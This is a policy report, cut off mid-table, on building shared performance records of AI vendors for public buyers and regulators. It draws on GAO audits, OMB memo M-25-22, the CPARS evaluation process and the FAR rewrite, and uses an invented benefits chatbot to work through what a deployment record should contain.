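# Shared Performance Records of AI Vendors as a Tool for Buyers and Regulators

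## What buyers of AI systems do not know, and what a shared record would add

A shared vendor record collects reports on how an AI vendor's systems performed across many deployments, and is open to more than one buyer or regulator. A deployment is one organisation's use of one AI system for a stated purpose. The US government keeps a similar record on federal contractors of all kinds, in a database called CPARS. Buyers of AI systems mostly have to find out for themselves how a vendor's systems have performed.

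This report uses one invented example throughout. A company sells a chatbot that answers the public's questions about benefits, such as who qualifies for food assistance, which papers to bring and when a payment will arrive. Forty public agencies have bought it, including counties, state departments and a few federal offices. The company rents the chatbot's language model from a model supplier, a larger firm whose general-purpose model is used in many other products. A forty-first agency, a county welfare department, is considering buying the chatbot.

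The forty agencies that use the chatbot know a good deal about it between them. At one, it kept quoting last year's income limit for two months after the limit changed. Another switched off the Spanish version. A third agency is delighted because its telephone queue has halved. A forty-first agency deciding whether to buy can learn almost none of this. It can ask for references, but the vendor will pick the three customers who give them, and the other thirty-seven could all be unhappy. It can call other customers if it can find out who they are and if someone there has the time and permission to talk. More likely, it will watch a demonstration, read the brochure and run a short trial, if it employs anyone who knows how to run one.

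### What US agencies keep from their own AI purchases

The problem in this invented case is real. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reviewed thirteen AI purchases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Its auditors examined the 44 contracts and agreements behind the purchases, which date from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials who ran the purchases. Four of the purchases came from the Department of Defense, four from Homeland Security, three from Veterans Affairs and two from the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's shared buying. GAO chose the thirteen for variety, so nobody can use the sample to estimate how common a problem is across government.

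None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, even when it abandoned a system. Officials explained that no policy required them to. GAO checked the departmental AI policies in effect in September 2025 and found that some praised the practice but none set up a formal process for it. Officials at every agency said they had worked out on their own how to buy AI, and that lessons from other federal buyers would help.

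Two of the purchases show what information gets lost. Veterans Affairs had a system called SoKat that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, to alert crisis responders. The department retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Any later buyer would want to know that, but the officials responsible did not document what they had learned, even though the department has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

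The other example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security. FEMA used a model that identifies damaged buildings in aerial images after a disaster. Its staff noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of doing so. FEMA kept the vendor for another twelve months, though it had retired the system by February 2026. In the meantime, the vendor had heard about faults that FEMA staff elsewhere in the country had no way to look up.

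GAO argues that later buyers could have avoided mistakes with this knowledge. That is plausible, but GAO does not trace any particular failed purchase to the lack of it, and any estimate of the loss is a guess.

Their other findings suggest that requiring agencies to keep written records would not be enough. A second FEMA team, which wanted generative AI to help draft plans for reducing disaster risk, used an existing contract to save time, then found that it gave them no right to require testing after the award. Officials on Maven, a Defense Department programme that searches imagery for potential military targets, learned that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account. A buyer who never defined good performance has little to report. The damage-assessment team could not share the model's outputs with its federal and state partners because FEMA had not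 obtained the necessary data rights when it signed the contract.

GAO made the same recommendation to four agencies, which was to change their policies so that officials must collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and submit them to a repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. In the reply letters that GAO printed with its findings, Homeland Security promised a revised guide by 31 July 2026, and Veterans Affairs promised, by 1 August, policies that specify which information staff must upload and when. GSA wrote that it had a plan, and the Defense Department gave no date. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in mid-July 2026, about two weeks before the two deadlines.

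### Memorandum M-25-22 and its repository

The idea of the repository came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. In April 2025 OMB issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually called M-25-22, which sets the rules under which most federal agencies now buy AI. The rules do not cover the intelligence agencies or national security systems. OMB gave GSA 200 days, until 20 October 2025, to develop a web-based repository of knowledge about buying AI. Only executive branch agencies may use it, so the county in the invented case could not log in.

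OMB does not require the repository to hold any specific material. Agencies "should" contribute tools, resources and good practices for sharing data, and these "may include" standard contract clauses and the prices that agencies have negotiated for common AI systems. In a footnote, OMB adds advice on performance-based buying and on contract provisions that support monitoring, testing and evaluation. A federal buyer might therefore find a clause that entitles it to test a vendor's system every quarter, but the list does not mention the results of such tests. The list is open-ended, so an agency could presumably choose to upload a performance report.

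This gap is strange because the same memorandum requires agencies to be able to gather such results. Their contracts must allow them to monitor and evaluate a system regularly. For independent evaluations, agencies must choose their own data, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to the data in real use. OMB also wants periodic reviews of whether a system is worth its cost, and criteria for when to stop using it. Contracts must not forbid an agency from disclosing test results "internally". OMB does not define that term, which could mean within one agency or across the government. However, the memorandum does not require agencies to share what they learn about how a vendor's system behaves in use.

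M-25-22 still appears to be in force. As of July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda contained no later title that rescinds or replaces it, and GSA (2026) aligned its own AI directive with it in March. The state of the repository is harder to establish because outsiders cannot see inside it. In a report published almost six months after the due date, GAO urged agencies to send their lessons to the repository but did not describe anything already in it.

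A newer GSA contract clause for AI purchases, in effect since 19 October 2026, could supply better material. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause, which gives a contractor seven calendar days to tell the government about any material change that degrades a system's performance or truthfulness, weakens its safety guardrails or increases bias in its outputs. If the benefits chatbot got worse after an update, a federal customer with this clause ought to hear of it within a week. Will mentions no arrangement for passing such notices to other buyers.

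### How a shared record differs from what buyers already have

Buyers do have other information, and they already share some of it. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to generative models from several companies. GSA officials told GAO that they run leading models through a battery of performance tests and track the results over time, partly to judge whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. Agencies can also use the platform's evaluation suite to measure and compare AI systems themselves. GSA is now turning USAi into a paid service. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reported that GSA aims to take over acquisition and testing for the agencies that subscribe.

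That is a useful pre-purchase test, which measures a model on a chosen set of questions before anyone depends on the answers. The forty-first agency would still not know what the chatbot did on the day the income limit changed, or whether the vendor took two days or two months to correct its answers. Officials who run some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. This is the opinion of a few officials and nobody has measured it, but if they are right, a test of the model leaves out the vendor's service, which matters more to the buyer's results.

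Vendors also supply documentation. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, federal agencies must now obtain model and system cards, which cover a model's training, the steps its maker took to reduce risks, and its benchmark scores for accuracy and bias. Some public buyers ask for FactSheets, standard forms on which a vendor describes its own product. A buyer can learn from these documents what a system is supposed to do and what problems its maker expects. But vendors write them and have no reason to dwell on problems their customers had, such as the agency's decision to switch off the Spanish version.

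An audit has neither weakness, because an outsider conducts it and can examine one system or organisation in much more depth than any routine report will. But audits are slow and expensive. GAO's audit took eighteen months, from October 2024 to April 2026, and FEMA retired two of the thirteen systems in the sample before it ended.

Public incident lists collect failures that reached the news or that someone had to report by law, but they don't record how much each system was used. Suppose a list has four entries for the benefits chatbot and one for a rival. If the chatbot has answered four million questions and the rival fifty thousand, the chatbot has one listed failure per million questions and the rival has twenty, even though the chatbot has more entries. A shared vendor record therefore has to include deployments where little went wrong, along with a count of how much each deployment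 used the system.

### Who would use the record

The forty-first agency, deciding whether to buy the chatbot, wants to predict how it will perform with the agency's own rules and public. It will care most about the few deployments that resemble its own. An agency deciding whether to renew knows its own experience thoroughly but has nothing to compare it with. If staff find that 4% of answers are wrong, they cannot tell whether the vendor is careless or benefits questions are hard. Before negotiating, they might also want to know that the vendor fixed the same fault for another customer in a week.

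A regulator would use the record to find patterns too faint for any one buyer to notice. Suppose that staff at each of the forty agencies catch, on average, one serious wrong answer a month. After the supplier updates its model, the average rises to three. An agency that sees three errors in a month has little reason for alarm. Even at the old rate, if errors arrive independently and at a steady rate, an agency would see three or more in about 8% of months, so about three of the forty agencies would do so in an ordinary month. But the agencies together would expect about 40 errors, give or take six or so, and would see about 120, far too many to put down to chance.

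The pool would also help identify the cause of the errors, which no single customer could do alone. If forty agencies with separate IT departments all see errors rise in the same chatbot, local mistakes are an unlikely explanation. If errors also rose that month in other vendors' products built on the same model, the model supplier would be a more likely source than the vendor.

### Four difficulties

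All of this depends first on the forty agencies filing truthful reports, which cannot be assumed. The agency with the worst experience has the least reason to report it, because writing up a failed chatbot takes staff time, benefits other buyers and puts the agency's own bad purchase on record. The vendor also knows about many of the failures but would rather not disclose them.

Agencies that do report may rate vendors too generously. An official who has to work with a vendor for two more years gains nothing by giving it a low grade, and a high grade avoids arguments. If most officials reason this way, ratings will cluster near the top of the scale even if the chatbots don't improve, and the next buyer won't be able to tell good vendors from bad ones.

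Some buyers will keep quiet because they fear retaliation. A vendor could dispute every critical entry, threaten to sue, or delay answering a critic's support requests. These are serious risks for a small county that relies on the vendor to keep its benefits line running. Vendors also fear unfair complaints, since a customer who configured the chatbot badly may blame the product, and other buyers will read the complaint.

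Even an honest record, with meaningful grades and reporters who feel safe, might not be very useful. A state department that uses the chatbot to give out office opening hours will report almost no errors. The forty-first agency can learn very little from that about how the chatbot would handle questions on housing rules from people who speak poor English. By the time enough comparable agencies have reported, the vendor may have replaced the model inside the product, so their reports would describe a version that is no longer for sale.

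## How the US government evaluates its contractors

US federal agencies have been writing formal reports on their contractors since the 1990s, and they consult each other's reports before they award new work. The reports cover almost every kind of purchase, from building projects to software. The rules for writing and using them are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal buying. The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025.

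### From separate files to one database

Steven Kelman, a scholar of public management, made the best-known case for using past performance, which in federal buying means evidence of how well a contractor did on earlier contracts. In *Procurement and Public Management* (1990), a book about federal purchases of computer systems, he argued that rules meant to prevent favouritism also stopped officials from using what they knew about a vendor. A company that had disappointed an agency could compete for the agency's next contract on equal terms if it wrote a good proposal, whereas a private buyer would have gone elsewhere. Kelman argued that if officials could act on their experience with vendors, good vendors would win more often and every vendor would have a reason to perform well after winning.

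This freedom could bring favouritism back, since an official can mark down a company out of dislike. To limit that risk, the federal government lets officials use their judgement but requires them to write it down, give reasons and let the contractor reply.

Kelman was able to act on his argument when he ran the White House's procurement policy office from 1993 to 1997. Congress wrote the use of past performance into law in 1994, and a final rule followed in 1995. Agencies could phase in the evaluations. A firm with no relevant history would get a neutral rating, and bidders could submit their own evidence. Agencies could use an evaluation to compare offers and pick a contractor, but only until three years after the contract it covered had ended.

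For years, agencies kept these evaluations in their own systems. A 2009 rule in the Federal Register made the Past Performance Information Retrieval System (PPIRS) the single database where all agencies would look them up. Officials could then read one another's reports but could not easily compare them, because the reports did not all use the same factors and grades. A proposal in the Federal Register (2011) offered standard factors and a five-grade scale, taken from the guide to CPARS, one of the systems that fed PPIRS. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2013), added a written definition of each grade. In 2019 the government merged PPIRS into CPARS, so officials now write and read evaluations in the same system.

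The federal government therefore took eighteen years to get from its first rule to a common set of defined grades. If forty agencies each reported on the benefits chatbot in their own way, they would start in the same position as the government in 1995.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose one of the federal offices in the invented case orders the chatbot for $600,000 a year through the Federal Supply Schedule. The Schedule is a set of contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance and that any federal agency can order from. The FAR's *Subpart 42.15* (2026) sets out how the office then evaluates the vendor.

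The order needs an evaluation because it is above the simplified acquisition threshold, the value below which agencies can use lighter buying procedures. The threshold rose to $350,000 for most purchases in October 2025. It applies to contracts and to individual orders, including Schedule orders. If an agency later expands a smaller order past the threshold, that order also needs an evaluation. Separate thresholds apply to construction contracts ($900,000) and architect-engineer contracts ($45,000). The subpart has no exemption for commercial products, so the order needs an evaluation even though the vendor sells the same chatbot to everyone.

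Agencies have sometimes raised the dollar threshold above which they must evaluate contractors. In a deviation from the standard rule, the Department of Energy (2019) required evaluations of companies other than small businesses only above $1 million. The department would not have had to evaluate a large vendor's work on a $600,000 order under that deviation.

The office must evaluate the vendor at least once a year and again when the work ends. An "assessing official" writes the report. Each agency decides who does this job, and if its procedures don't specify anyone, the contracting officer, who signs and manages the contract, does it. The assessing official should generally get input from the technical staff, the contracting and programme offices and, where appropriate, the product's end users. For the chatbot, those users could include members of the public who asked it about their benefits,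 but the procedure doesn't require anyone to survey them.

The assessing official grades the vendor on several factors and writes a narrative to support each grade:

- the technical quality of the product or service;
- cost control, unless the price is fixed;
- keeping to the schedule;
- management or business relations;
- the vendor's treatment of small subcontractors, if the contract requires a plan for using them;
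- anything else that applies, such as unpaid taxes or a failure to file required reports.

A chatbot subscription normally has a fixed price, so officials do not rate the vendor on cost control. They have to record nearly everything a later buyer would want to know about the chatbot's answers under technical quality. They may divide a factor into subfactors, such as accuracy in Spanish, but do not have to.

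Each grade has a definition and a standard of proof:

| Grade | Performance and problems | Evidence the official should give |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Meets the contract's requirements and exceeds many of them; few minor problems, with highly effective fixes | Several significant events that benefited the government, or one very large benefit; no significant weaknesses |
| Very good | Meets the requirements and exceeds some; some minor problems, with effective fixes | One significant event that benefited the government; no significant weaknesses |
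| Satisfactory | Meets the requirements; some minor problems, with satisfactory fixes | Only minor problems, or major ones that the contractor overcame without harm to the contract; no significant weaknesses |
| Marginal | Misses some requirements; a serious problem that the contractor has no fix for yet, or only a weak one | A significant event that the contractor had trouble overcoming, its effect on the government, and the notice that told the contractor of the deficiency |
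| Unsatisfactory | Misses most requirements and will probably not recover in time; fixes do not work | Several such events, or one that is serious enough alone, and the notices sent to the contractor |

All five grades measure performance against the contract. A contractor cannot get less than satisfactory merely for failing to do more than the contract requires. Suppose the chatbot quotes last year's income limit for two months. If the contract requires the vendor to load new limits within five working days, the vendor has missed a requirement and may deserve a marginal grade. If the contract doesn't mention updates, the official has little basis for a grade below satisfactory, even though the chatbot has misled thousands of people.

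This makes GAO's findings about weak AI contracts more serious. The Maven officials would have had trouble justifying a low grade in CPARS under their early contracts. The FEMA team would have had the same trouble because it kept no record of its complaints to the vendor, and the evidence for a marginal grade should include the notice that the contractor received. Officials can write such notices only while the contract is running, before the annual form is due.

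When the draft is ready, CPARS notifies the vendor, which has 14 calendar days to send comments, a rebuttal or more information. If the agency and the vendor disagree, a reviewing official above the contracting officer must review the dispute. The agency makes the final decision, unless it is challenged in court, and the vendor's response stays attached to the evaluation.

Other agencies can see an evaluation while the vendor is still disputing it. The evaluation becomes available to source selection officials no later than 14 days after the vendor receives its notice, with a flag if a review is still pending. Another agency may therefore read a grade that the reviewing official later changes. Withholding the evaluation until the dispute ended would be worse for buyers, because a vendor could hide a bad report by prolonging the dispute.

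Agencies use an evaluation until three years after the work under the contract or order ends, or six years for construction and architect-engineer work. Because this period starts when the work ends, early evaluations on long contracts stay in use longer than later ones. If an agency files its first evaluation one year into a five-year order, another agency could still be consulting it seven years later.

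While an evaluation is in use for source selection, only government personnel and the contractor may see it. According to the FAR, disclosure could harm the government's commercial interests and the contractor's competitive position, and make government less efficient. The vendor can read its own evaluations but not its rivals'. The county welfare department in the invented case is not a federal agency, so it cannot look up any vendor's evaluations.

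The government does publish some more objective information about contractors. A contracting officer who terminates a contract for default must report it within three calendar days to a separate register, most of which is public. The register also includes substantiated allegations of human trafficking and final findings that a contractor supplied defective pricing data. A 2010 statute keeps performance reviews off the public register, but these entries do not count as reviews. The county could therefore find out that a federal agency had terminated the chatbot vendor's contract for default, but not that three other agencies had graded the vendor marginal.

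### From evaluations to the next award

When a federal agency asks companies for proposals, it must tell them in general terms how it will weigh past performance. Nash, Edwards and Castellano (2026) found this requirement twice in the existing Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and once in the rewritten text, so bidders will still get this notice.

The agency's evaluators then gather what they can about each bidder from CPARS and other sources. The Court of Federal Claims' *Sheela Inc. v. United States* (2026) describes an Air Force competition that drew 25 proposals in late 2024. The Air Force warned bidders in the solicitation that it might consult the government's databases when setting a confidence rating, its judgement of how likely a bidder was to perform well. The evaluation board used CPARS along with questionnaires and evaluations that the bidders had supplied. A second group of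 officials thus interprets the CPARS grades, deciding which old contracts resemble the new one and how much to trust each report.

### What the rewrite changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that would keep only provisions required by statute or needed for sound procurement. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, published model text for each part. Agencies then adopted that text through class deviations, which let their staff depart from the official rules before formal rulemaking is finished.

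Part 42 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) covers contractor evaluations. Sharpe's *Class Deviation No. 2026-00011* put the new version into effect at the Treasury in January 2026. Contracting officers at the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, have used it since 16 March under the department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026). Sharpe lists the policy on past performance among the statutory requirements that the rewrite had to keep.

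The rewrite renumbered the procedure but left most of it unchanged, including the five grades, 14-day comment period and three-year limit. Evaluations must now describe the purpose of the contract in non-technical language and rest on objective facts, supported by performance data, both of which were previously only recommended. An official who has never measured the chatbot's error rate will find the second requirement harder to meet. The rewrite also ended an exemption for AbilityOne, a programme through which agencies buy from nonprofits that employ people with disabilities.

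The law firm Crowell compared the old and new texts and found two less prominent changes. Agencies no longer appear to have an explicit duty to check monthly or quarterly whether their staff have filed the required evaluations, though they must still monitor compliance. The new rule also covers adding contractor comments that arrive within the 14 days, whereas the old one required agencies to add comments that arrived after that period, so a vendor that misses the deadline may find it harder to get its comments into the record.

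The most discussed change is to the purpose of evaluations. The old text called past performance information relevant "for future source selection purposes", and the new text drops the words "source selection". *What's Changed in Past Performance Evaluation* (Hayes, 2026), a post on a contractor-advice blog, says that since 1 April 2026 agencies "are now directed" to use this information throughout the buying cycle, including when deciding whether to extend a current contract.

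According to Sharpe's official summary, past performance information "may be used throughout the acquisition lifecycle", and the National Archives (NARA) used the same wording for its own staff. This permits officials to use the information but gives them no new duty to do so. The 1 April cut-off applies only to a label. Evaluations on contracts awarded before that date should still be marked "Source Selection Information". Later evaluations don't carry the label, but they remain closed to the public because the new text still restricts access to authorised personnel.

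Officials could also use evaluations during a contract before the rewrite. Many federal contracts contain options, which let the agency extend the work on terms already agreed. According to the Federal Register, a commenter on the 2013 rule wanted officials to have recent performance information before deciding whether to exercise an option, and the drafters changed the section on options in the final rule in response. The rewrite's wording makes a wider range of uses easier to defend, but an official could already consult CPARS before renewing the chatbot contract.

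None of this is a final regulation yet. OMB (2026) announced in June that two more packages of proposed rules would follow the first. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the FAR Council published the first package on 23 June and the second on 18 September, covering 36 parts between them. Part 42 was not on the SBA Office of Advocacy's list for the first package. It was also not in the second, which Wiley analysed in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Wiley expected the third and last package of proposed rules to come out in 2026 as well.

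The old Part 42 remains in the official code, but agencies that have adopted the deviation follow the new version. Wiley, describing the rewrite as a whole, says virtually all federal agencies have adopted the deviations. The text could change again, since some proposed rules for other parts have gone further than the deviations they replace. Congress has separately told the Defense Department to move from grades towards a record of verified negative events.

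### Buying an AI system under these rules

Many AI purchases would never be recorded in CPARS. In the invented case, most of the forty agencies are counties and state departments, which do not have to file reports there, so CPARS could hold at most the reports from the few federal offices. Some federal purchases would also be missing. The Defense Department buys some prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are not FAR contracts and so fall outside the rule. Reports on classified contracts are also kept out of CPARS.

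A low price can also exempt an AI system from evaluation, because the threshold depends on what the agency pays, not on how many people the system affects. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. An agency could give the product to its entire staff without coming near the $350,000 threshold. Subscriptions at ordinary prices can also fall below the threshold when agencies buy them a year at a time. A three-year order for $450,000 needs an evaluation, but three one-year orders for $150,000 each do not, even if the same people use the same chatbot throughout.

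The rule clearly covers Schedule orders that are large enough. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that GSA proposed in September 2026 to move the procedures for placing these orders into its own regulations. The move would not remove the duty to evaluate the orders, because that duty is in Part 42.

If the agency does file a report, it may be about the wrong company. Agencies often buy software from resellers, and an evaluation generally covers the entity that performed the contract. A reseller that delivers the licences on time and responds to the agency's emails could earn a very good grade even if the chatbot was poor. The assessing official can describe the chatbot in the narrative, but the grade goes on the reseller's record, and a later buyer who searches for the chatbot's maker may not find the evaluation. The supplier of the underlying model is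 even further removed from the contract. If six vendors build products on its model and all six products get worse after an update, CPARS might contain an evaluation of each vendor but none of the supplier.

The hardest difference to capture in an annual form is that the product keeps changing. A bridge or a delivery of desks is largely the same on the day the official grades it as on the day the contractor handed it over. Suppose the chatbot works well from January to June, the model supplier replaces the model in July, and wrong answers triple until the vendor fixes the problem in October. In December the assessing official has to give one grade for technical quality for the whole year. A grade of Satisfactory might be a fair average, but it would hide the fact that an update broke the product and the vendor took three months to fix it, which is what the next buyer most needs to know.

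A careful narrative could include all of that, and the subfactors could separate the accuracy of the answers from the speed of repairs. The FAR already allows both, so an agency could start without a new rule. However, each agency would choose its own subfactors. One might count wrong answers per thousand questions while another counted complaints, and their grades would look comparable when they were not.

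## Deciding what to record about an AI deployment

The forty agencies that use the benefits chatbot must all fill in the same fields for their reports to be comparable. Most fields should require a more specific answer than a paragraph of prose.

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a form that many US state and local governments already use, shows the problem with prose answers. It asks vendors 23 open-ended questions on topics such as data, testing and intended use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. The answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that buyers needed, partly because vendors tended to see the form as marketing or as a low-risk chore. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, so a vendor could answer the question about performance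 without giving a number.

Buyers have less reason than vendors to advertise the product, but they could also be vague in an open text box. An entry like "Works well, some trouble with Spanish" would be little help to the next agency. It would be harder for buyers to give only a general impression if the form had fields for how many answers staff checked and how many were wrong. The form still needs one open box for things its designers didn't foresee.

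### Company, product, version or deployment

The designers also have to decide what each entry is about. Filing by company is simplest, but a company that sells a good translation tool and a poor chatbot would get one reputation for both.

Filing by product avoids that as long as product names correspond consistently to systems, but often they don't. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. Filing by product name would split the evidence about those capabilities in two. Conversely, the benefits vendor can replace the model inside its chatbot and keep the name, which would mix reports on two different systems.

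A separate entry for each version would solve this but leave few reports for each version. If the vendor releases a version every two months, forty agencies' reports are divided among six versions a year, and the newest, which the next agency to buy would get, has hardly any. Two agencies can also set up the same version so differently that their results have little in common.

A deployment is the smallest of the four units, and an entry about one can include the version, the setup and the people who used it. But the results depend on the buyer's work as well as the vendor's. For example, a county that uploads an out-of-date policy manual will get bad answers from a good chatbot. Others may also be able to guess which agency wrote the entry, which matters to a county that fears its vendor.

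Filing results by deployment still seems best, because readers can combine them by version, product or company but can't recover them from a company's overall grade. The reporter should start a new line of results within the entry whenever the model or the setup changes.

### Naming the companies

Entries can be totaled by company only if everyone reporting them writes the company's name the same way, and federal agencies don't. Their published inventories of AI uses include a field called vendor_name. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reproduces that field for systems labeled "high-impact," the federal term for AI that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies listed 445 such systems and filled in the vendor field for 115. A blank does not mean the agency built the system itself.

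Nine of Homeland Security's entries name NEC, which makes face recognition software. Five list the vendor as "NEC". The other four have "NEC (algorithm only)", "NEC (Nippon Electric Company)", "CBP TVS, NEC Algorithm" and two sentences about who contracts with whom. An exact search for "NEC" would miss those four. OpenAI appears as "OpenAI", "Open AI" and "Microsoft / OpenAI". One laboratory listed Python, a programming language, as its vendor.

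Some agencies withheld the vendor's name. The FBI entered "AI Service Provider" for three licence plate readers and a language system, so a reader can't tell whether one company supplied all four. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for four uses of facial recognition. If agencies like these joined a shared record, they could at least give each unnamed company the same code in every entry, so that a regulator with the key could connect the entries.

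For everyone else, the effective remedy is for the reporter to pick the company from a list that gives each company's registration number, and for the record's operator to track mergers and name changes. Federal contractors already have such a number. A small firm that sells only to counties might not, so the operator would have to issue one.

The form also needs separate fields for the reseller, the vendor and the model supplier. The Social Security Administration lists "Microsoft / OpenAI" as the vendor of its Policy Assistance Tool, a pilot it files under benefits processing. Readers can't tell from this entry whether Microsoft sold the tool and OpenAI made the model, though they might guess so.

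### Versions, settings and safeguards

The entry needs the model's exact identifier and the dates on which the deployment used it, because a name alone is not enough to identify the model. Suppliers make many updates without announcing them, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, so even a precisely named model can change. Some identifiers contain a date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", but one that ends in "latest", such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", does not identify a fixed version.

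The same model can also behave differently depending on its configuration, which includes its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), the documents it can search, its filters and how people reach it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of how people reach it in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They put identical questions from nine standard tests to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the ordinary chatbot and the developer interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach a model. They submitted each question to the two interfaces within seconds and repeated it five times.

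Systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface than in the chatbot, with differences of 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems. Rankings also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the developer interface (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chatbot (90.8% to 93.9%). A buyer relying on that test would have picked a different model depending on which interface the tester used.

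Wang and colleagues then tried to make the developer interface behave like the chatbot. They added publicly circulated system prompts for five systems, but the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each difference.) Changing the sampling settings did not help either. The researchers could not rule out that the supplier served different versions by the two routes, so configuration may not explain the whole gap. They also used standard test questions rather than real conversations. According to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), researchers have barely tested how much the route matters for health questions. It would be rash to apply the 3.4 points to a benefits chatbot. But the experiment suggests that a county could not work out its chatbot's configuration from the outside, so the vendor will have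 to supply it.

The central issue in a dispute about voting information before the November 2026 US midterms was a missing configuration field. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI platforms on questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

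NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web. Anthropic's explanation is plausible. According to its *System prompts*, Anthropic's own apps start each conversation with instructions containing up-to-date information, and updates to these instructions do not apply to the developer interface. Anthropic publishes only the version that some chats use when web search is off. But if the nonprofit's web results were comparable, missing safeguards can't be the main reason for the errors. Readers could have checked this if the testers had published each result with its date, the interface used and whether web search was on.

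An earlier test of five models' election answers also used developer interfaces. Its organisers, who described the test in the Las Vegas Sun, warned that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

The benefits vendor builds its chatbot on the supplier's developer interface, so a county cannot assume that the chatbot has the same safeguards as the supplier's own app. The entry should list which safeguards were on and the dates they were on. It should also give a version number for the chatbot's instructions, which is enough to show when they changed. The entry can leave out the full text, which the vendor may want to keep secret and which could help someone trying to get around the instructions.

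### What the system did, and for whom

The task field should describe the work narrowly. "Customer service" is too broad, since it would cover both a chatbot that gives out office hours and one that explains housing rules. The field should also state whether the system only gives information or helps make decisions, because a wrong answer does more harm if it stops someone's payment.

The entry should describe the people served, especially the languages they use. In the voting test, 32% of the Spanish responses were refusals, errors or non-answers, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An agency with few Spanish speakers could therefore report a good overall figure that would mislead a county with many. The form should also count unanswered questions separately from wrong answers, because otherwise a vendor could lower its error rate by making the chatbot refuse more often.

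Recording exposure, the amount of use, lets later readers calculate the failure rate. For a chatbot, it is probably best to count questions rather than conversations, since one conversation may contain one question or twenty.

A reported error rate should come with a definition of what counts as an error and an explanation of how it was measured. Gardner reported that 13.9% of voting answers were wrong or outdated and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Both measures are reasonable, but if one agency used the first and its neighbour used the second, the first agency's chatbot could look more than twice as bad even if both performed equally well. Whoever reports the results should also state how staff chose the answers to check. Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample, because someone who receives a confident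 wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

Negative events are failures specific enough to record as facts, without a grade. For example, the chatbot was down for a day, it disclosed a person's case details, or the agency switched off one of the chatbot's languages. The form should define each type of event in advance so that agencies don't record the same kind of failure under different labels, such as "data breach" and "minor display issue".

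The entry should describe any human review because it affects how the other numbers should be interpreted. If caseworkers read every answer before it goes out, few mistakes will reach the public, but the vendor does not deserve the credit. An agency without spare caseworkers would get worse results from the same product.

For each fix, the reporter should give four dates: when the fault began, when the agency noticed it, when the agency told the vendor, and when the fault ended. A reader who had only the first and last dates would blame the vendor for the weeks before anyone told it about the fault.

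### A complete entry

Here is an entry for one of the forty agencies, a county, with invented companies and figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter and period | County human services department, 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Vendor | Vendor V, with its registration number; bought directly, no reseller |
| Product | Benefits chatbot, on the county website |
| Model supplier | Supplier M, with its registration number |
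| Model version | M-4 until 7 July; M-5 from 8 July |
| Configuration | Vendor's instructions, version 12 until 5 October and version 13 from 6 October; county uploads its policy manual, vendor loads income limits; web search off |
| Safeguards | Removes Social Security numbers; declines to predict decisions on individual cases; both on all year |
| Task | Answers questions about eligibility, documents and payment dates for food and cash assistance; takes no part in decisions |
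| People served | County residents; 74% of questions in English, 24% in Spanish, 2% in other languages |
| Exposure | 60,000 questions: 31,000 to 7 July, 15,000 from 8 July to 5 October, 14,000 from 6 October |
| Measured results | Caseworkers checked a random sample against the manual. Wrong on a stated fact: 24 of 600, then 36 of 300, then 12 of 300 |
| Unanswered questions | 4% in English, 11% in Spanish, from the chatbot's logs |
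| Human review | None before an answer goes out; caseworkers check about 100 answers a month afterwards |
| Negative event A | Quoted the old income limit from 1 March; about 310 answers affected |
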